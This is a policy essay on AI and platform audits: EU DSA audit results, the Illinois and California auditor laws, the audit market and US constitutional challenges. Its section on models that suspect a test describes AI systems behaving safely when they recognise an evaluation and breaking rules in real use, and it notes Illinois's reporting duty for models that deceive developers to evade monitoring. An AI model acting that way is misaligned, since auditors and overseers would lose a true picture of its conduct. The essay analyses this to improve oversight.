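Platforms pay the full cost of the audits, in addition to an annual supervisory fee to the Commission. Heine's complaint of "undue burdens" may be fairest here. Wikipedia, which a charity runs, must commission the same kind of audit as Google, and much of the work of checking so many obligations is no smaller for a platform with less income. If most of the money pays for documents showing that other documents exist, even a rich platform has a reasonable objection.

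### What the Commission did with the findings

A negative audit opinion carries no penalty of its own. Only the Commission can punish one of these platforms for breaching the Act's special duties, with fines of up to 6% of the platform's worldwide annual turnover. According to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026), fines had reached €870 million by December 2026. X accounts for €120 million of this and the Chinese marketplaces AliExpress and Temu for the rest.

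The audits don't seem to have led to any of the three fines. The Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaches of transparency duties that it had been investigating since 2023, before the first audit reports existed. X is challenging the fine with the support of the US government. The Commission fined AliExpress, whose first auditor had declined to judge how it managed systemic risks, €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The third fine was for Temu, which breached its duty to assess risks and had to submit a plan to fix this by 28 August 2026, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #9*. Temu was one of the two services without a published audit report at the end of 2025.

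The Commission has gathered evidence mainly by asking the platforms directly. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information by January 2026, 15 of which had led to investigations. Auditors' findings can still help, and the Commission doesn't publish everything that prompts an inquiry. But Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, and that it has never formally addressed the auditors' refusal to judge whether platforms meet the duties under investigation.

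Pornhub and Stripchat, two pornography sites, provide the best comparison between auditors' findings and the regulator's. In the 2025 round, FTI found that Pornhub failed to protect minors, while Stripchat's auditor gave it the only fully positive report of the year. In March 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against both. Both sites let users confirm that they were over 18 with "a simple click" (Euronews, 2026), which the Commission did not consider effective protection. It also found that the sites had not assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*).

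If the Commission confirms its findings, Pornhub's auditor, FTI, was right to fail it on protecting minors, while Stripchat's auditor gave a clean report to a site that children could enter with a click. Stripchat's auditor may have a partial defence, because the Commission's guidelines on minors appeared only in July 2025 and earlier benchmarks were looser. Against its auditor's advice, Pornhub again refused in its 2026 risk assessment to verify ages across the site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running.

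On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the Act has worked, as part of a review due by November 2027. The Commission can improve the audits without waiting for the review, because Article 37 already empowers it to set rules on how auditors work. For example, it could require auditors to publish the evidence they gathered on a duty under investigation, even if they don't give an opinion.

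## Illinois and California: audits of the companies that build the most capable models

Illinois will require the companies that build the most capable AI models to undergo a yearly audit, similar to the one the EU requires of large platforms. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect in January 2028. California and New York already required these companies to publish safety plans, but Illinois was the first state to make them hire an outsider to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explained in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California enacted two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires companies to hire one.

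The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. New York's legislators had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

### Which companies need an audit

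The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty therefore doesn't cover a company with $50 billion in revenue that trains only small models, or a start-up with $400 million in revenue that has trained one of the largest models in the world.

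Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

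The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow its framework and review it every year, but it chooses its own thresholds for danger. The law firm Akerman loosely compares this approach to federal securities law, because Illinois makes companies disclose what they do but doesn't decide which models or outputs are good or bad.

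### What the auditor has to check

The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10 of the Act. Its duties include following the framework, publishing a summary of risk assessments when the company releases a new model, and regularly sending the state a summary of the risks from internal use. Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A thorough auditor could therefore examine the test results behind a company's claim that its model can't help anyone build a weapon.

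The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report must disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above 50 until extra safeguards are in place. The auditor can compare the test dates with the release dates. If the company tested one of five new models two weeks late, the auditor should report a deviation. But if the company raised the limit from 50 to 70 before releasing a model that scored 65, the auditor may have nothing to report, as long as the company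 published the change and a justification within 30 days.

The EU's audits of online platforms have the same weakness, since platforms supply the benchmarks, but an auditor with reservations about a benchmark is supposed to record them. Under the Illinois Act, auditors are to recommend how the company can comply better, but they need not assess whether the framework is strict enough. A draft federal bill of June 2026, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also have auditors judge the framework's strictness, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The auditors would need a federal licence and would report twice a year.

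The Illinois Act also doesn't set an assurance level. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't specify how much evidence the auditor needs to conclude that a company has substantially complied.

### Access, publication and penalties

The company has to give the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, it can make the auditor read these materials on its premises and forbid notes or copies. This is understandable for a document that describes how to get past a model's safeguards, but without notes it will be hard for the auditor to show later how they reached a conclusion, and for a second auditor to check it. The Act also doesn't mention access to the model itself, so a company might dispute a request to run new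 tests on it.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve, or require a company to get anyone's consent before replacing one. A developer could therefore change auditors after a single audit, as X did after its first EU audit.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company has to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify each kind of redaction. The audit clause entitles the state's Attorney General, on request, only to a copy "with redactions". Another clause keeps any unredacted copy in the state's possession secret, so the legislators seem to have expected officials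 to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. The reviewer of Meta's housing advertisements, by contrast, reported directly to the government.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can face a penalty for skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a false statement or breaking its own framework. A bad audit report isn't a violation in itself, but a finding that the company broke its framework gives the Attorney General a reason to sue. This makes the Illinois law stronger than New York City's law on hiring software, under which an employer can publish a very bad audit result and still comply.

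The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of $50 billion in annual revenue, so the publicity may matter more. The penalties also give companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

Illinois can't use a failed audit to keep a model off the market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a power of that kind in a June 2026 essay quoted by the California committee. Qualified outsiders would test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would be closer to how Nevada licenses slot machines than to the Illinois law, which Anthropic supported.

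### Why a clean audit says little about decisions on people

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the auditor checks how the company manages catastrophic risk, not whether its models make correct decisions about individual people.

Suppose an insurer uses one of these models to decide 10 million claims a year, and the model wrongly refuses 100,000 of them. The developer could pass its Illinois audit with no deviations, because wrongly refused claims don't involve weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control, however badly they affect patients. The auditor would have no reason to look at the insurer's files and no right under the Act to see them, since the audit duty binds the developer and not its customers.

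Auditing controls makes sense when the danger is a rare catastrophe, because a random sample of requests would almost certainly miss the dangerous ones, just as a random sample of air passengers would. The auditor can learn more by finding out whether the company has a filter for dangerous requests, how it tested the filter, and who can switch it off.

But a documented control can do very little, as the auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate found when they reopened tax files that officials had supposedly checked in full. An Illinois auditor could similarly repeat some of the company's safety tests. The Act requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, but it is unclear whether reading the company's own test reports would be enough.

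### California's designated auditors

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates an official status for auditors, called "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

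No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The main legal incentive for an audit applies when someone sues over harm caused by an AI system. The fact that the audit followed a standard identified under the law is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Earlier drafts offered companies much more. At first, certification would have been an affirmative defence to a claim for injury or property damage, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone had been harmed by following a certified medical chatbot's advice, the certificate could have defeated their claim however careless the developer had been. A later draft replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have needed strong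 enough evidence to rebut. Under the law as enacted, the court can weigh the audit alongside everything else.

The enacted version seems the best of the three, because a system that works well in general can still fail one person. Its wording is odd, though, because it makes the fact that an audit took place relevant but doesn't mention what the auditor found. An injured person would presumably want to see the findings, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish them. An IVO has to report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on the results of its audits.

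On 24 August 2026, legislators also removed the bill's standards for how well AI systems should perform, along with the seven-member state commission that would have written them. One criterion was whether a system's level of risk was appropriate to its purpose and to the people it affected. The California Chamber of Commerce had reasonably objected that seven people couldn't have enough expertise for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

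They also changed what an audit under the bill would examine. An earlier draft defined an audit as an assessment of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, a "covered AI audit" assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. Unlike the Illinois Act, SB 813 isn't limited to the largest developers, so an IVO could audit a company that sells hiring software. The auditor might have asked under the earlier definition whether the software picked suitable people, but can now give a favourable opinion without testing any of the software's decisions, if the company has suitable procedures for complying with the law.

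### A register of auditors

From January 2029, California's second law, AB 1405, will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must give the agency their procedures and explain the basis for any claims about how accurate their methods are. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

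Auditors don't have to pass an exam to register. Nevada, by comparison, approves a gambling laboratory's test methods in advance. The California law does prohibit auditors from evaluating their own work, and a firm can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with that company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law prohibits this only while the audit is under way.

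Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This will make it easier for the large accounting firms to enter the market. The quality of their audits will depend on how well standards written for accountants suit testing an AI system.

AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is one of its most useful rules because a reader can then tell whether the auditor found no problems or wasn't allowed to look. But the auditor only has to give the report to the audited company.

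Illinois therefore requires audits but does not license auditors, and California's register of auditors comes with no audit requirement. California's designation criteria are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first companies to hire auditors in Illinois probably won't be able to choose from a list of designated ones.

California legislators had repeatedly tried to require audits. Earlier drafts of the state's 2025 law on frontier developers and of a law on companion chatbots required a yearly audit, but the enacted versions did not. Another bill, AB 1018, would require independent audits of automated systems that make "consequential decisions" about people, which comes much closer to auditing the decisions themselves. It was still awaiting a Senate vote in July 2026.

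### Whether the auditors exist

Opponents of the Illinois Act argued that companies couldn't obey it because nobody was qualified to do the audits. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, called the audit requirement an "impossible compliance obligation" in a letter to legislators. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, wrote that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

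Some evidence for this view comes from people who want more audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found the field fragmented and its work largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British government's technology department, identified problems with the quality of audits, the skills of auditors and their access to information.

Supporters of the Illinois law reply that the requirement will create the auditing profession. The NYU Stern Center considers the objection weak because developers, regulators and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time available at roughly a year and a half. The law also requires few auditors. If ten companies qualify and each audit takes 20 people, 200 auditors would be enough, even if each worked on only one audit.

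Europe's experience partly supports the reply. Large accounting firms were soon ready to audit online platforms once the law required it. They found real errors where a duty was concrete, but mostly checked procedures where it was vague. A legal requirement seems able to produce auditors within a couple of years, but someone must still write the audit criteria. In Illinois the developers will write the most important ones, and in California the legislature cut the proposed body that would have written them.

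The Illinois Act's competence requirement is also easy to meet. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that had hired a few such experts for an earlier project might qualify.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, told Senator McNerney that designating auditors under SB 813 was premature because California hadn't yet decided which uses of AI need an audit, or what an audit should examine. Opponents in Illinois made nearly the opposite argument, that the state shouldn't require audits before it had qualified auditors, so a legislature that accepted both arguments could take neither step first.

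The Alliance is more persuasive about the quality of designated auditors. SB 813 doesn't require an applicant to have done a minimum number of audits, to hold a recognised accreditation or to have independently validated its methods. Customers and courts may still treat the state's designation as a sign of quality. The Government Operations Agency could fix this by adding these requirements to its criteria.

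The Alliance also pointed out that SB 813 doesn't explain how a standard becomes "identified", although this affects which audits count in court. It worried that companies would feel forced to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits, and asked the legislature to stop plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit to prove negligence. Instead of audits, it recommended risk management programs and impact assessments, in which a company studies the likely effects of its own system. These can be useful, but Green's objection to agencies that report on their own projects applies to companies too.

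The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supports outside assessment but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York's hiring law as an example of a law too narrow to change much. The same criticism applies to the Illinois Act, at least for people who worry more about being refused a loan than about biological weapons.

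The Center wants assessors to show that their tests measure what they are supposed to measure. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that this is notoriously difficult, and experts don't agree on which risks matter most or how people will use a system after release. An earlier report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommended both investigating particular harms thoroughly and testing against fixed standards. Fixed standards are better for enforcement because a failed test can trigger a definite consequence, such as an order to fix the system. But an auditor who applies only those standards may miss harms that their writers didn't foresee.

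### Evaluators inside the companies

Some recent proposals would embed outside evaluators within AI companies, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. Anthropic suggested a looser arrangement in its June 2026 proposals for legislation, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Developers would have to work regularly with at least one qualified evaluator and give that evaluator unredacted risk reports, access to their most capable models and reasonable answers to questions.

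The evaluator would then publish a review of the company's latest risk report, including any disagreement with its main claims. Evaluators couldn't disclose confidential information, such as a model's design or cost, but would otherwise be largely free to publish their concerns, including any about the company's conduct during the review.

In some ways both ideas go further than the Illinois Act. People who work inside a company for months can notice things that an annual visitor would miss, and can ask an engineer why a test result looks strange. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would publish their own reviews, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the auditor's report and could remove an embarrassing passage by claiming it is confidential. Anthropic's proposal would partly solve this kind of problem, because the evaluator would comment publicly on whether the redactions to a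 company's risk report were appropriate.

Without a law of this kind, a company can stop admitting evaluators whenever it chooses, so evaluators who write a harsh report could lose access. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed that evaluators' dependence on developers was "pretty concerning", and added that Redwood could survive losing its official relations with developers.

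The Illinois Act solves only part of this problem, because a developer that has to be audited can still change its auditor. The market is also small. If ten companies need audits and a specialist firm works for three of them, losing one client could cost the firm a third of its income.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outsiders bring independence and specialised skills, but insists that they can only supplement a company's own safety work. It considers them most useful when a model is close to a dangerous level of ability, or when testing requires classified knowledge that the developer lacks. A strictly annual audit could miss the point at which a model gets close to that level. If a company releases a model the month after an audit, the model could be in use for most of a year before an auditor examines how the company tested it.

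### Models that suspect a test

Any audit that relies on tests depends on the assumption that the system will behave the same way in use. Some AI models can recognise a test, which weakens that assumption.

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 90% of the auditor's tasks as tests, and 10% of its customers' tasks. The auditor would see violations in 0.1% of tasks, while customers would see them in 0.9%. In 3,000 tasks, that is about three violations for the auditor and 27 for customers. Running more tests wouldn't help, because it would only make the auditor's estimate of the 0.1% rate more precise.

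A test can still be valid if the model suspects it is being tested, because the model may behave exactly as it would have anyway. The auditor's figure in the example would also be correct if the model suspected a test just as often in real use. The auditor needs to know how the model behaves, and how often it suspects a test, both in testing and in real use. The model's written reasoning can provide some evidence, although it may leave out some of what affects the model's behaviour.

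For ordinary decisions about people, an auditor can largely avoid the problem by sampling decisions that the model has already made. If an auditor in November picks a benefit claim that the model refused in March, neither the model nor its operator had any information at the time that the claim would be audited.

This doesn't work for catastrophic risks, because nobody wants to wait for real cases. But Illinois requires developers to report within 72 hours if a model deceives them to get around their monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. An auditor could use these incidents to check whether earlier tests had given any warning. The auditor can also have people attack the company's safeguards directly, for example by trying to reach files that the model isn't allowed to open, so the result doesn't depend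 on whether the model tried.

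## American constitutional limits on compulsory audits

No company seems to have challenged the Illinois audit duty in court, but opponents of such laws could raise several arguments under the US Constitution. They could argue that a compulsory report forces a company to express opinions, that a limit on unequal results makes it discriminate by race, that an inspection takes its trade secrets, or that AI is a matter for the federal government. Most of these arguments protect private companies, so a state can audit its own benefits software far more freely than it can make an insurer audit its claims software.

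### Compelled opinions and compelled facts

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. If a law makes a company convey a message on a controversial subject, courts generally apply "strict scrutiny". The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and burdens speech no more than necessary, and few laws pass. Courts use a much lighter test for "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech, such as advertising, where the state needs little more than a reasonable justification. This test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers who had to include certain facts about their fees in their advertisements.

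A compulsory audit report could fall under either test, depending on its content. The best guidance comes from two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

The first concerned a 2022 California law that required businesses to write a risk report before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. They had to consider eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", and plan how to reduce the risks. NetChoice, the trade association that later opposed the Illinois Act, sued. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith held for a panel of three that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. A business can't estimate how likely children are to see harmful material without first deciding what is harmful. For example, a service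 may show more material about eating disorders to a student who researched them for school, and people disagree about which of that material is harmful. Because the law also required businesses to act on their answers, the judges thought it made those businesses censors for the state.

California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the judges replied that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government receives the compelled speech. Sending an audit report to a regulator instead of publishing it therefore doesn't remove the First Amendment problem if the report consists of compelled opinions.

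Less than three weeks later, the same judges ruled on a California law that made large social media companies report to the state twice a year. The companies had to say whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category, how often people had viewed those posts, and how many appeals had succeeded. The trial judge had considered the required reports factual, but *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) held that they would reveal a company's views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

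The judges blocked the requirement to report statistics along with the definitions, so a reporting requirement can still be blocked even if it covers only numbers. One audit might find that independent doctors disagreed with 240 of 3,000 sampled insurance denials. Another might find that a platform left up 240 of 3,000 posts that spread disinformation. Both findings are counts, but the second depends on a political judgement about each post.

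Other parts of the rulings are more encouraging for audits. In the NetChoice case, the judges contrasted the children's risk reports with a California privacy rule that makes businesses handling the data of at least 10 million consumers disclose how many people asked them to delete or correct it. They called those disclosures "purely factual" and added that a duty to measure certain risks and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem". In the X case, the judges didn't decide whether California could make a company describe how its automated moderation works and when people review the results. They also suggested, without ruling on it, that a law might require a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without having to explain why it removed them. An auditor would need such a sample to check the decisions independently.

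Lawyers disagree about how far the first ruling reaches. The law professor Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, predicted that it would help to invalidate many laws that require impact or risk assessments, including laws on AI. The privacy group EPIC, which had supported California, read the ruling more narrowly. Its *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) emphasises that the judges objected to one provision because it concerned harmful content. The opinion supports EPIC's reading, since the judges called the fear that their ruling endangered other assessment laws "misguided". But both rulings came at an early stage and decided only what was likely, and other appeals courts don't have to follow them.

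On this reasoning, a US version of the EU's systemic-risk audits would be the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because a platform would have to say which lawful posts harm elections or teenagers. New York City's impact ratios for hiring software are much safer, since they come from a fixed calculation. The Illinois Act falls in between, because whether a developer tested a model before releasing it is a fact, but the developer's published assessment of catastrophic risk is partly a prediction. Illinois could reply that a model's ability to help someone build a weapon can be tested, and isn't a political question in the way that the meaning of hate speech is.

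Neither ruling involved an outside auditor. A company might object to having to publish an auditor's criticism of it, even if it doesn't have to give its own opinion. The state could answer in part that courts allow compelled speech that is incidental to regulating conduct. The judges in the NetChoice case rejected that argument because the risk report requirement mainly compelled speech. A law that capped an insurer's rate of wrongful denials at 2%, and used an audit to check it, could more plausibly be described as regulating conduct than a law that required only a report. A pass mark may therefore make an audit easier to defend under the First Amendment, although it can create a different problem if it concerns race or sex.

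### Limits on unequal results

Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, can make an employer liable for disparate impact even if nobody intended it. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds only governments, and the Supreme Court has interpreted it as prohibiting only intentional discrimination.

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why legislators prefer to focus on results rather than intent. Results are much easier to observe, while it is hard to say whose intention counts when a model discriminates: that of the people whose past decisions are in the training data, the developers, or the employer that uses it. The chapter surveyed 75 state and federal bills on AI discrimination and found that more than 80% regulated outputs, by requiring companies to test, audit, report or adjust them.

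The constitutional doubt concerns changing decisions because an audit finds racial disparities. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates qualified at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Mostly white firefighters then sued and won. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of their racial pattern was itself intentional discrimination under Title VII. The city could have justified doing so only with strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable.

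The Court didn't decide whether the Constitution permits disparate-impact rules at all. Doubts grew in 2023, when it ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Critics argue that if a government can't treat people differently by race, it can't pressure companies to do so by punishing unequal results. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues for reading both decisions narrowly, so that organisations can correct a biased system, even one that never mentions race. The chapter would apply the same standard to human decision-makers and AI.

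An employer that receives an unfavorable audit can face the same dilemma as the city in *Ricci*. Suppose its software selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 150 of 1,000 Black applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.50. The rejected Black applicants may sue if the employer keeps the software, and the 300 selected white applicants may sue if it discards the results and starts again. The ratio alone isn't strong evidence of liability, because the employer might be able to show that the software picks people who do the job well. An auditor who also tested whether it does, and looked for a less discriminatory alternative, would give the employer a better basis for either choice.

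The timing of a correction matters too. The Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. If an employer finds that its software penalises career gaps and that gaps don't predict performance, it could remove that factor before the next round of hiring. Adding points to the scores of Black applicants would be much harder to defend.

Opponents also worry about accuracy. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI," according to *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026). This objection is stronger against some audit criteria than others. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims from Hispanic patients and 2% from everyone else. The insurer can lower the first rate to 2% by correcting mistakes,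 without taking a valid payment away from anyone else. But if 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from another. A limit on errors is therefore easier to defend than a limit on unequal selection, though a critic could still object if the insurer corrected errors for only one group.

A law that requires an employer to publish a ratio but not to change it is even easier to defend, because the employer doesn't have to treat anyone differently. New York City's law sets no minimum ratio, which probably helps it here.

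In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules low priority. His order didn't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge had already held that the vendor of screening software could be liable as the agent of the employers that used it.

A year later the Justice Department went further and challenged a broad Colorado act, passed in 2024, that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact. The department argued that this violated the Equal Protection Clause. According to the complaint, quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, a duty to prevent unequal outcomes "effectively requires" companies to use race, sex and religion when they build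 and run their models. The department also objected that the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In 2022, the same department had obtained the settlement that limited racial gaps in the delivery of Meta's housing advertisements.

The department's argument probably goes too far if it means that every duty to reduce unequal outcomes forces companies to use race. A company could comply by removing a factor that doesn't predict anything useful. But it would usually need to estimate affected people's race to find that factor, and a strict limit might tempt it to adjust scores directly. No court seems to have decided the question for an AI law.

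### Trade secrets and access

A company can also object to giving an auditor access. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter notes that developers may resist sharing information about their training data because they treat it like a trade secret. The vendor of Barcelona's recruitment platform refused to show even its customer how the software ranked candidates.

The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned test data that a pesticide manufacturer had given to the government. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. But a manufacturer that submits data to get permission to sell a product, knowing that the government may disclose the data, can't later claim that the disclosure took its property. A state therefore has considerable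 freedom if it sets the conditions in advance, though the outcome could depend on whether it is licensing a product or demanding the secrets of one already on sale.

Inspection also threatens trade secrets less than publication does. A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, which needn't happen if an auditor reads it under a duty of confidentiality and publishes the error rate but not the model. Illinois protects companies further by letting them forbid auditors to take notes, which may help the law in court. A better compromise would let auditors keep working papers under seal, so that a second auditor or a judge could see them if someone disputed the findings.

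Some audits can avoid exposing trade secrets. To estimate how often an insurer wrongly denies claims, an auditor needs the patients' files and the decisions, but not the model's parameters. The cryptographic proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed would let a company show that it had applied a fixed rule while keeping the rule secret. An auditor looking for a hidden instruction, like the one in Eddie Tipton's lottery program, would still have to see the code.

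The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, also restricts how the government can demand records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels could be punished for refusing without first having a chance to get a neutral person to review the demand. Some closely regulated industries have less protection. A legislature can avoid most of this problem by letting a company take a disputed request to a judge before it faces a penalty, as Meta could under its housing settlement.

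Trade secrets therefore seem to be a reason for careful rules on access rather than a general bar to audits. Still, a company that disputes every request as a trade secret issue can make an annual audit last much longer than a year.

### Federal power over state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge them. He also threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states that kept these laws. In the January 2026 memo setting up the task force, the Attorney General complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" that make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

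That complaint has some merit for audits. A company that sold hiring software in 20 states with different audit criteria might have to pay for 20 audits. States could reduce the cost by accepting each other's audits, but they are not required to.

The executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Constitution gives federal law priority over conflicting state law, but Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026) explains that "federal law" here means statutes passed by Congress, treaties, and regulations that agencies adopt under powers Congress gave them. An executive order only directs the federal government's work. To defeat a state law, the administration has to either persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute.

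By the end of October 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Later attempts also failed. A new bipartisan draft in the House had met "withering criticism" from leading members of both parties, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

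The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. A state law that favoured local companies would be much more vulnerable to this argument than one that applied the same audit to every company selling in the state.

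The main test so far has been a lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block the act before it took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. This was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

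The court never had to decide whether that act could take effect, because Colorado replaced it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law is narrower and applies from January 2027. It makes companies tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, and explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them. People can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that refused 100,000 applicants might well argue that reviewing every refusal is not commercially reasonable.

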